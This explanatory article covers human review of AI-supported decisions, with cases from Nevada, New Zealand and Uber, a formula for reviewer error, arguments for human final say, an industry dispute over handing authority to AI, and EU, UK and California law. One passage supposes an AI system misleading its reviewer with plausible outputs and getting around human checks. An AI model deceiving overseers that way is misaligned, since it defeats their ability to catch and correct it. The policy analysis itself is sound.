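# Human review of AI-supported decisions and the tools that keep it effective

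## What it means to keep a human in the loop

In human review of AI-supported decisions, a person checks what an artificial intelligence (AI) system proposes before it takes effect. For example, suppose someone claims unemployment benefit, and an AI system reads the file and recommends refusing the claim. A caseworker at the benefits office must sign the refusal before it goes out. The caseworker can sign it as it stands, rewrite part of it, or set it aside and grant the benefit.

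An *AI-supported decision* is one for which an AI system supplies a score, recommendation or draft that a person may accept, change or reject. The *reviewer* is the person who assesses the AI's output. A reviewer *overrides* the output by refusing, modifying or replacing it. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in software that runs on language models, lists the formal right to override among the basic forms of oversight. The *final output* is whatever takes effect once the reviewer has finished, which may be the AI's unchanged wording or the reviewer's own.

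Nevada has a very similar arrangement for appeals of unemployment benefit decisions. A state employee, the referee, hears the evidence and used to write the ruling alone. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes a new process in which a Google tool reads the material from the hearing, checks it against Nevada law and drafts a ruling that the referee must sign. According to Gizmodo's account of the original plan, a referee who disagrees revises the document, and the agency then looks into the discrepancy. The contract requires that state workers find the tool's decision correct nine times out of ten. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong law or overlooked documents, but the agency's director says it has fixed these faults. Officials say drafting takes about five minutes and the human check takes 10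 to 30. The Nevada Independent has since reported that the tool is now in use.

People can disagree about whether an AI output is a recommendation. New Zealand's public accident insurer, ACC, uses a language model to search the records of people on weekly compensation for sprains, strains and similar injuries. ACC maintains that the tool only flags claims for staff to look at. But *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider* (Bradley, 2026) describes internal documents showing that, in the trial, the model had to give every claim one of three labels: "cannot assess", "client on track" or "suspend". A case manager and then a clinical advisor looked at the claims it had labelled "suspend". By the definition above, a "suspend" label is a recommendation because it gives a person an answer that they may accept or reject.

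### In, on and out of the loop

A human is *in the loop* when an AI output takes effect only after a person has assessed it. In the Nevada example, nothing happens to the appellant until the referee signs. When a human is *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports a seminar discussion of driverless cars in which one remote supervisor looks after a whole fleet. The cars refer critical situations to the supervisor but make the decision themselves when it cannot wait.

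In *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), Kevin Baum and Johann Laux distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop by their causal roles. A person in the loop is "constitutive", meaning that the process produces no output without that person's contribution. A person on the loop is "corrective", meaning that they are outside the default causal chain but can prevent, modify or override its output. As a rough test, a person is in the loop if decisions would stop when that person went home for the day.

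An appeal comes after a decision has taken effect, and a person looks at the decision again only if someone contests it. *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions* (Walton, 2026) reports an interview in which an ACC executive defended the tool and stressed that clients have the right to appeal. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) studies Colorado's unemployment system, which has both appeals to an administrative law judge and a quarterly audit in which quality teams re-examine a random sample of decisions. Appeals catch only the errors that someone notices and has the stamina to fight, while audits do not depend on a complaint but cover only the sampled decisions.

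People may also help design a system but never see individual cases, which leaves them *out of the loop* for each decision. ACC also began working this way in 2018, when it started accepting most new claims automatically. RNZ's *ACC jobs could be at risk with new automatic system* (2018) reports that in the first week the system accepted 60 percent of 33,000 claims without staff having to assess each one. The insurer therefore has people out of the loop when a claim comes in, in the loop when it is considering a suspension, and available on appeal afterwards.

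Sources use these phrases differently. An expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines for the European Commission, as summarised by the law firm Kramer Levin, use "on the loop" for both involvement in the design cycle and monitoring. Keeping the two separate is clearer, because a designer who has moved on to other work cannot stop a wrong refusal.

The timing of human review matters most for actions that nobody can undo. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, focuses its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) on the period while a system is running. It considers this period the most consequential for oversight because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect. AI agents, which carry out a task through many actions of their own, can remove that chance without anyone intending it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*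 (2026) describes a request for approval that comes after an irreversible action as "notification rather than control".

Having a person in the loop does not guarantee an effective check. A caseworker who signs everything is in the loop by any definition, but Baum and Laux hold that such rubber-stamping provides no meaningful oversight, and that a person on the loop who can actually monitor the system may do better. People with the authority to override an algorithm may also be unable to use it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Its advisors had the authority to change the category, but the EDPS notes that some local managers discouraged or forbade them from doing so.

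### Officials and raters

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to several origins. In aviation, the human was there to prevent unintended harm, and in the debate over autonomous weapons, to authorise consequential actions. In machine learning, the human supplied feedback and labels from which a model could learn. Two rather different groups of people now review AI-supported decisions.

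One group consists of officials and professionals whose decisions settle individual cases, such as caseworkers, court attorneys, doctors who read scans marked by an AI, and programmers who check AI-written code. The same person may also have a second role. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who corrects the AI's report on one patient and also reports a pattern of such errors to the people who maintain the system.

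The other group are *raters*, whose verdicts developers use to train or test a model. A rater may mark an answer as right or wrong, or pick the better of two. (A person who decides between two AI systems arguing opposite sides is a judge.) *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) follows tutors who do similar work, reading the logs of students' conversations with an AI and giving structured feedback on its answers. The student has already read the answer by then, so the tutor's correction can only help later.

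A mistake has different consequences in the two groups. If a caseworker misses a wrong refusal, one claimant loses money, while a rater who approves a wrong answer during training rewards the model for that kind of answer, and the error may come back in outputs the rater never sees. But both groups make much the same kind of judgment, and the results can be counted in much the same way.

### The arithmetic of review

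Human review removes some errors and adds others. Gaube and colleagues treat it as a signal detection task, in which the reviewer looks for cues that something is wrong and acts when the evidence seems strong enough. The reviewer can miss a real error or raise a false alarm.

Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong. The *catch rate*, *c*, is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The *false-overturn rate*, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones. After review, two sorts of error remain: wrong outputs that the reviewer missed, *e*(1 − *c*), and right outputs that the reviewer spoiled, (1 − *e*)*f*. Together they give

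final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without review, the error rate would be *e*. If a reviewer corrects a share *c* of the AI's errors and wrongly changes a share *f* of its correct decisions, review lowers the error rate only when *c*·*e* is greater than *f*(1 − *e*). The break-even point is *e* = *f* / (*c* + *f*). If the AI's error rate is below that, the same reviewer introduces more errors than he or she corrects.

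This can happen quickly. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 decisions, a reviewer catches 40 percent of the AI's errors and wrongly overturns 2 percent of its correct outputs. A tool then raises the catch rate to 80 percent and cuts false overturns to 0.5 percent.

| Reviewer | AI errors | Errors missed | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool (*c* = 40%, *f* = 2%) | 50 | 30 | 19 | 49 |
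| Without the tool | 10 | 6 | about 20 | about 26 |
| With the tool (*c* = 80%, *f* = 0.5%) | 10 | 2 | about 5 | about 7 |
| With the tool | 2 | fewer than 1 | about 5 | about 5 |

When the AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, the unaided reviewer corrects 20 but introduces 19 new ones, so the total barely falls. When the AI improves and makes only 10 errors, the same reviewer, performing no differently, leaves more than 20. With the tool, the reviewer reduces those 10 errors to about 7. But once the AI makes fewer than about 6 errors in 1,000, even a reviewer with the tool adds more errors than they correct, so review would worsen the results of an AI that makes only 2.

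Urging reviewers to be more suspicious is unlikely to help here. Reviewers who override more readily will probably raise both *c* and *f*, and when errors are rare, a rise in *f* affects more decisions than an equal rise in *c*. At 10 errors in 1,000 decisions, one extra percentage point of false overturns spoils about 10 correct decisions, which is as many as reviewers could fix by catching every error.

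The formula assumes that the reviewer replaces every caught error with the right answer. This is always true for a yes-or-no decision, but in a written ruling with findings of fact, a legal basis and a sum of money, the reviewer may replace one mistake with another. If only a share *r* of the reviewer's replacements for wrong outputs are right, *c* falls to *r* times the share of wrong outputs overturned. The formula also counts all errors equally, although refusing a person who qualifies may do far more harm than paying one who does not. Finally, it treats *c* as fixed, but people who see a machine get things right day after day may come to rely on its advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for themselves. This tendency is known as automation bias.

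The formula is also limited to the outputs that reach a reviewer. In ACC's trial, claims classed as "suspend" went to manual review, so this check could not catch a claim that the model had wrongly put in another class.

An organisation cannot work out *c* and *f* from its records of overrides. In the invented example, the unaided reviewer overturns 39 outputs when the AI makes 50 errors, and about half of those overrides are right. When the AI makes 10 errors, the reviewer overturns about 24 outputs, of which about 20 were correct. Either total could be taken as a sign of diligence. ACC's real figures have the same weakness. According to the executive whom Walton quotes, ACC's tool had flagged roughly 2,100 claims by December 2026, and staff left half unchanged and altered the rest. This suggests that staff do not simply follow the flag, but it does not show how many of the decisions to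 change a claim or leave it alone were right.

Finding out requires cases whose right answer is already known. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the EDPS suggests planting simulated anomalies among the outputs and recording how accurately and how fast operators respond. It also suggests measuring the error detection rate alongside the override frequency. The planted errors give an estimate of *c*, and correct outputs in the same test would give an estimate of *f*. The quality of both estimates depends on how closely the planted errors resemble the ones the AI really makes.

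The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983, in a passage the EDPS quotes, that an organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is working. Some practitioners expect to resolve this difficulty by gradually withdrawing the person. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) reports that nearly all of its interviewees described the human in the loop as today's default, and that many expected a move to the human on the loop as confidence in the systems grows.

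The alternative is to make the reviewer better with tools, which may themselves use AI. People can like a tool that doesn't help them. In Colorado, Magesh and colleagues gave adjudicators an AI system that drafted follow-up questions for claimants and employers. The adjudicators rated it highly, and its results beat the agency's historical record, but in a randomised trial those who used it worked no better or faster than colleagues without it. The tool in the table doubled the catch rate and cut false overturns to a quarter, but a further improvement in the AI undid its benefit. Can real tools improve the reviewer as fast as the AI improves and its work becomes harder to check?

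## Why people are given the final say

Many people would object if a benefits office let its AI refuse claims without a caseworker's signature. Some would worry about mistakes. Others believe that someone must be accountable for a refusal, or that a claimant should be able to put their case to a person. Some hold that people must decide what counts as a good outcome, and some don't trust AI systems with unchecked power. If the caseworker spoiled as many decisions as they corrected, accuracy would give the office no reason to keep paying their salary, but the other four reasons could still apply. Those reasons require a caseworker with particular powers and information, which a rule that somebody must sign does not provide.

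### Correcting errors

The most familiar argument is quality control. AI systems make mistakes, and a person who reviews each output can correct some of them. A reviewer who corrects more mistakes than they introduce should therefore have the final say.

This argument depends on how well the reviewer performs. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined whether governments had evidence for it. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 passed or proposed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk-scoring tools used by American criminal courts and a child welfare agency. He sorted them by the main principle each gave for the human role. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed that people keep their discretion, and seven called for human involvement to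 be "meaningful". Green found the documents partly through news stories and academic articles, so they may over-represent rules that had attracted attention.

He compared these policies with published research on how people work with algorithms and concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies require. People tend to accept bad advice and reject good advice, and their overrides often make decisions worse.

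But Green also cites a study of the child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Much of his evidence concerns predictions that nobody can check when the decision is made, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. A referee, by contrast, can look up the law that a draft ruling cites. Whether review works therefore has to be judged separately for each system.

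Green's remedy, which he calls institutional oversight, puts that burden on the agency. An agency that wanted to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions would first have to justify it in writing. It could not use an algorithm that violated fundamental rights or suited the decision badly, even with a human reviewer. If it planned to rely on human review, it would need evidence that the review works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It would then publish the justification, and could start using the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved it. Green does not want governments to rely on algorithms alone or to give them up altogether.

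The agency would have to estimate the catch rate and the false-overturn rate before using the tool on real claims. Those estimates would go out of date as the AI improved, so one approval at the start would not be enough.

### Answering for the decision

When an office wrongly cuts off someone's income, somebody should have to explain why, and face consequences if they were careless. Nobody can dismiss an AI system for misconduct or make it pay damages, so a person must make the decision. On this argument the reviewer's accuracy hardly matters, because people can be held accountable however well they decide.

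One might reply that accountability does not require a reviewer. The head of the agency could answer for every refusal, as a car manufacturer answers for its brakes. Adding a reviewer may even weaken accountability, because it gives the agency and its supplier someone else to blame.

Green similarly argues that the policies he surveyed, by promising human oversight, lend legitimacy to faulty systems and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility onto the staff who operate them. Allegheny County defended its screening tool by saying that it would have few if any unintended adverse effects because workers were willing to use their own discretion. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed judges to consider risk scores in sentencing because the judges remained free to decide how much weight to give them. These assurances are worth very little if the workers and judges can't tell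 a good score from a bad one.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone gives way in a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, although the operator had little control over what happened. A caseworker with three minutes for each refusal and a manager who dislikes changes would fit the description. The caseworker would have signed the wrong refusal, so an inquiry would probably start with them.

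The argument from accountability can still hold if each party is responsible for what it controls. Reviewers can fairly answer for the quality of their checks once they have the authority to refuse, and enough time and information to use it. The organisation should remain responsible for the system and the reviewers' working conditions. Poland's employment advisors, some of whom had managers who forbade them to change the algorithm's category, could not fairly have answered for the result. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that a reviewer can be responsible on paper while relying too heavily on the machine in practice. He wants agencies to ensure that staff can actually use their right to override, and to keep monitoring over-reliance after a system goes into use.

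### A hearing by a person

Suppose a claimant left a job to look after a sick parent, and the rules allow benefit to people who had good cause to leave. Before refusing the claim, the office owes the claimant a chance to explain to someone who can understand the explanation and change the result because of it. The office must therefore leave the decision to a person if only a person can do this.

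Green cites Reuben Binns for a version of this view, which holds that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision involves ethical and contextual analysis. Green also cites research in which people found algorithms' decisions less fair and less trustworthy than human ones, and felt dehumanised when an algorithm evaluated them.

The weak point of this argument is the claim that only a person can understand, because language models can now process an explanation, generate a sensible follow-up question and write a reply that addresses what the claimant said. Many claimants might also prefer a correct answer today to a sympathetic wrong one in six weeks. Green notes that the legal scholar Aziz Huq has doubts about a general right to a human decision.

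A defender can concede much of this and still argue that part of a hearing's value comes from the relationship between the official and the claimant. The official could one day be in the claimant's place, and must give reasons to someone who can argue back. This narrower argument still applies to the claimant with the sick parent, but it is weak when the only question is how many weeks somebody worked.

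It also calls for a reviewer who has contact with the person affected and gives reasons. A reviewer who sees only an AI's summary of the file has not heard from that person, even if the result is accurate. Nevada's referees hear the evidence themselves, but a tool now drafts the ruling. Whether the appellant has had a hearing in this sense depends on how willing the referee is to rewrite the draft in response to what the appellant said.

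### Supplying the values

Data can't determine how many ineligible people a benefits office should be willing to pay in order to avoid refusing one eligible person. The people who live with the consequences should settle such questions, either directly or through officials they can hold to account. If an AI system makes the decision alone, it settles these questions by default, so a person should have the final say.

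A legislature could, however, settle the trade-off once and have the AI apply it the same way to everyone. A reviewer who reconsiders it in each case brings in private values as well as public ones. Green cites American studies in which judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

There are good reasons to have rules, but no legislature foresees every case. Green describes judges, social workers and other officials who apply policy to individuals as having to balance treating everyone by the same rule against responding to each person's circumstances. There is no objectively right balance. Human judgment is most useful where following the letter of a rule would defeat its purpose, and much less useful in routine cases.

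To use that judgment, the reviewer must know the reasons behind an output. A bare label such as "suspend", which the model in the New Zealand trial had to give, doesn't show which reasons favor the claimant and which count against them. The reviewer can accept or reject the label but can't weigh those reasons against each other.

For raters, the argument from values is often the main one. When a rater picks the better of two answers to a moral question, there may be no answer key to check the choice against, and the choice itself helps set the standard the model learns. So it matters a great deal who the raters are and whose views they represent, and a higher catch rate would not settle who they should be.

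### Power that nobody checks

The last of the five arguments is that developers cannot yet be sure what a highly capable AI system would do if it had real power and nobody could overrule it. If its aims turned out to be wrong, it might do irreparable damage. Until there is good evidence that such systems are safe, people should keep the power to reject their decisions and to stop them. This applies even if people are worse than the AI at every individual decision, just as a company's treasurer doesn't need to be a better trader than the traders to cut off their funds.

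Having a person approve each output may not prevent the danger, because a system that was trying to mislead its reviewer would produce outputs that looked fine, and the reviewer would approve them. People may also give their power away without any deception. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could weaken human influence through many small improvements, without a sudden takeover. By replacing human labour and thinking, the paper argues, AI can erode the ways people control the economy and the state, such as voting and consumer choice.

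These objections count against relying on a person's signature for every decision, but people still need the power to stop the system. That power has to cover the whole system, and the system must not be able to get around it. The people who hold it need an independent way to notice when something has gone wrong. Approving individual actions is still useful for the few that can't be reversed. The argument for giving people the final say applies only until there is enough evidence to trust the system, so those who rely on it should say what evidence would be enough.

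### When the AI is the better judge

Giving people the final say does harm wherever the AI decides better than they do. Computers play chess far better than people, so a player who overruled one now and then would usually make the position worse. If an AI were equally superior at choosing drug doses, more patients would die under a rule that let reviewers overrule it.

A person can take a computer's advice and still be responsible for the decision. But if the advice is nearly always right, a sensible person will nearly always follow it, and having the final say becomes a formality. Organisations that took the advice would probably outcompete those that refused it.

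Chess is an unusually favourable example because every game has a result and anyone can count the wins. Where outcomes are similarly quick and clear, an AI can build a similar record, and the case for letting it decide is strong. It cannot build such a record for situations without precedent, or for questions of values, where people may disagree about what counts as a good outcome.

Even if an AI system never made errors, there would be other reasons to give people the final say. Somebody would still have to answer for the decision, and a claimant could still want a hearing. Anyone who keeps a less accurate person in charge for these reasons accepts some worse decisions and should be prepared to say how many.

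A few people would let AI decide much more than drug doses. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who writes that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". (An AI is aligned if it does what the people responsible for it intend.) Teslo objects that it is unclear how anyone could establish that an AI was fully aligned, or where most of humanity would give its consent.

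John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued for keeping people in decisions even if developers solve the alignment problem. In a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Schulman, 2023), he predicted that AI would come to outperform people at basically all jobs. Companies run by AI would then operate much faster than those run by people, and there would be strong economic incentives to let AI run institutions. The same might happen in armies and governments, and none of this would require an AI to disobey anyone.

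Schulman proposed a "leash" that the AI system holds itself. Before any consequential action, such as making a large transaction or firing someone, the system must ask a person for approval. The person has to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just press "Okay," so the AI might have to teach them the background first and even quiz them. Schulman thought developers could start at once, because a simple version, in which an assistant asks before spending its user's money or passing on a password, would already be useful against fraud.

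Schulman called the idea deeply flawed. Approval would slow everything down, creating a lot of pressure to get rid of it. He thought a more serious problem was that regulators, once involved, would be pressured to stop AI from doing things it should be able to do. He compared this to the New York subway, which still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. The quiz has another weakness, which Schulman did not mention. An AI that teaches the reviewer also chooses what the reviewer learns, so a person could pass the quiz without ever hearing the best reason to refuse.

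### The dispute of November 2026

Three years after Schulman's talk, the leaders of the largest AI companies were publicly arguing about the same question. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. She attributed this to unnamed sources. Supporters of this view point to self-driving cars, saying that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all.

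Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February 2026, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

Rival executives had been criticising the idea of a handover without naming Anthropic. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads AI work at Meta. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

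Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had attacked what he calls the "silent consensus" that AI will come to run companies and governments in a lecture at Harvard in October. He thinks people share this belief because the outcome seems inevitable, whether or not they like it. "I reject the forfeiture of human primacy," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). But he admitted that he might have to reconsider if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors, as Schulman expected them to. Ball later published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), noting that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

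Amodei answered Mills's report on the day it appeared, writing that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes his refusal to sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination "at the altar of efficiency or security". Amodei distinguished between AI that governs people, which he opposes, and AI that completes a particular task. In a follow-up report, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), his examples of such tasks are driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. His views on these are mixed, but he thinks more autonomy for AI is "clearly desirable in many cases". He would consider limits on how freely AI may develop more powerful AI.

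Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with his criticism of the slogans. Axios told Castro that it stood by its story. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

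Not everyone believed his denial. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and says that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements, but objects that most AI companies reject a handover without having a better plan. The only alternative Mowshowitz considers no worse is not building superintelligent AI at all.

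The executives' public statements are closer than their quarrel suggests. Castro observes that Altman's comments resemble Amodei's stated position, and all of them sell systems that take over more and more human work. The remaining dispute is over where automating a task ends and governing begins. The line is fairly clear for a cancer drug but much less clear for an unemployment appeal, because an AI can write the whole ruling, and the ruling is also an act of government towards one citizen. If the referee can't realistically refuse to sign it, the AI is governing as well as completing a task.

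## What the law counts as meaningful human involvement

Lawmakers have also had to decide when a signature like the referee's counts as meaningful human involvement. Under data protection law in the EU, the UK and California, special rules apply to a decision only if no person was meaningfully involved in it. The EU's AI Act instead requires companies that build or use certain AI systems to make it possible for people to oversee those systems, whether a person or the system makes the final decision.

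### The line in Article 22

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the European rule to a French law of 1978. That law barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed someone's behaviour. The EU adopted a broader version in 1995 and carried it into Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

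Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or "similarly significant" effects. Refusing someone a benefit has a legal effect, and the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant one. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

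Article 22 therefore covers human review at two points. Review before a decision can keep it from being solely automated, while review afterwards, on request, is a safeguard for decisions that were solely automated. The later review can't substitute for the earlier one. If a benefits office's AI refuses a claim and a caseworker looks at it only when the claimant complains, the refusal was still solely automated.

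Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017, a decision counts as "solely" automated unless someone with the authority and competence to change it is meaningfully involved and considers all the relevant data. A caseworker who signs every refusal unread doesn't meet that standard, so an office can't use such sign-offs to escape the rule, even though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it.

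In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a harder case, in which one company produced a score and another acted on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency to explain. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept secret how it weighted each factor, arguing that the lender made the decision and SCHUFA only supplied information.

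The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant would have had no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender could not have explained a calculation it had never seen.

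After SCHUFA, an output that its maker calls a recommendation can count as a decision because of how other people use it. New Zealand's ACC maintains that its tool only flags claims. EU law doesn't apply there, but under the court's reasoning, whether a flag counts as a decision would depend on how heavily staff rely on it, which is hard to establish from records. If a score is right 98 percent of the time, careful and careless reviewers will both agree with it nearly always, and the court's test of whether someone "draws strongly" on the score does not obviously distinguish between them.

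In the largest recent case, the regulator found no human review to assess, so this difficulty did not arise. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber for automatically suspending drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customers' ratings were too low. Persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* explains that the investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022. Part of the fine was for telling drivers too little about the automation. In Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the authority's deputy chair said, "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human." Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

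The European Commission proposed amending Article 22 in November 2025, but the EU has not adopted the change. The Commission's draft would have let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision instead. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that the Commission split into two laws. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, reports that by October 2026 the part on AI had become law, while the part on data, which covers the GDPR, had not reached the final negotiations.

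National governments seem reluctant to make the change. In early 2026, the digital rights network EDRi found that their first compromise text appeared to drop the changes to Article 22 (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and talks can start once the European Parliament has settled its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). In late November, campaigners were still urging lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). LDH, a French human rights league, had also submitted the Uber drivers' complaints.

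### The British version

The UK still distinguishes solely automated decisions from those with meaningful human involvement, but it has changed the rules for automated ones. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have allowed organisations to take significant decisions automatically, with tighter limits where sensitive data such as health records are involved. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A sham review can make a decision unlawful altogether in the EU, while in the UK it more often means that the organisation failed to provide the safeguards it owed people.

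Article 22A also puts the test into the statute. A decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explained the phrase in draft guidance on 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome;
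- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should be meaningfully involved in every decision about a person. Spot checks aren't enough, because the cases nobody checks have had no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement. The ICO also wants organisations to record how the reviewer took part.

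This guidance is probably still a draft. It went out for consultation, and on 13 November 2026 the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on these subjects as "forthcoming". The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

In work also from March 2026, the ICO applies the test to recruitment. Employers told the regulator that their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose candidates themselves. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that, in practice, employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. In its case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones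 and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Those rejections are solely automated, even though the manager clicks the button.

Suppose 1,000 people apply, and the tool marks 100 of them green, 300 amber and 600 red. The manager studies every green file and half of the amber ones, then rejects everyone else without opening their files. The 600 red candidates have had an automated decision and, by the same logic, so have the other 150 amber candidates. The employer owes safeguards to these 750 people but not to the other 250. To tell the two groups apart, it would need a record of which files the manager actually read. A log of clicks would not be enough, because it would show a human decision for all 1,000.

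A strong candidate wrongly marked red has practically no chance of being reconsidered, however well the manager reads the green files. The same is true of the ACC claims that the model did not mark "suspend".

The ICO lets employers either arrange a real review of every candidate or accept that they are making automated decisions and provide the safeguards. A recruiter who goes through all the scores, answers and CVs before deciding would satisfy the first option. That takes much of the labour the software was supposed to save, so I expect many employers with large numbers of applicants to find the second option cheaper.

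Organisations' survey answers about their own practice are a poor guide to whether human involvement is meaningful. In 2024 only 1 percent of UK businesses that handled digital personal data reported using automated decision-making. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" instead, and infers that true automated decision-making is rare because people remain involved. But the recruiters also called their tools decision support, and the ICO found that they were wrong. The same document cites a survey in which 84 percent of organisations that had adopted AI said they check its outputs, which the manager in the case study could also have said truthfully.

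### California's definition

California's privacy regulator finalised rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, and businesses must follow them from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

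A business that meets this definition avoids the rules' duties for significant decisions, such as telling people about the technology in advance and, with some exceptions, letting them opt out. The requirement to analyse other relevant information is the hardest part to meet. A manager who studies a red score carefully but never opens the application behind it would not meet it.

### A duty to build for oversight

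The AI Act's rules on human oversight instead apply to systems it classes as high-risk, which include many tools for hiring, credit assessment, law enforcement and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. If a manager reads every application properly, the hiring decision falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the software must still comply with the AI Act.

Article 14 is mainly addressed to the *provider*, the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market. The provider must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Some of the necessary measures may be part of the product, and the provider can leave others for its customer to carry out. Together they must enable the people who oversee the system to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

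- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

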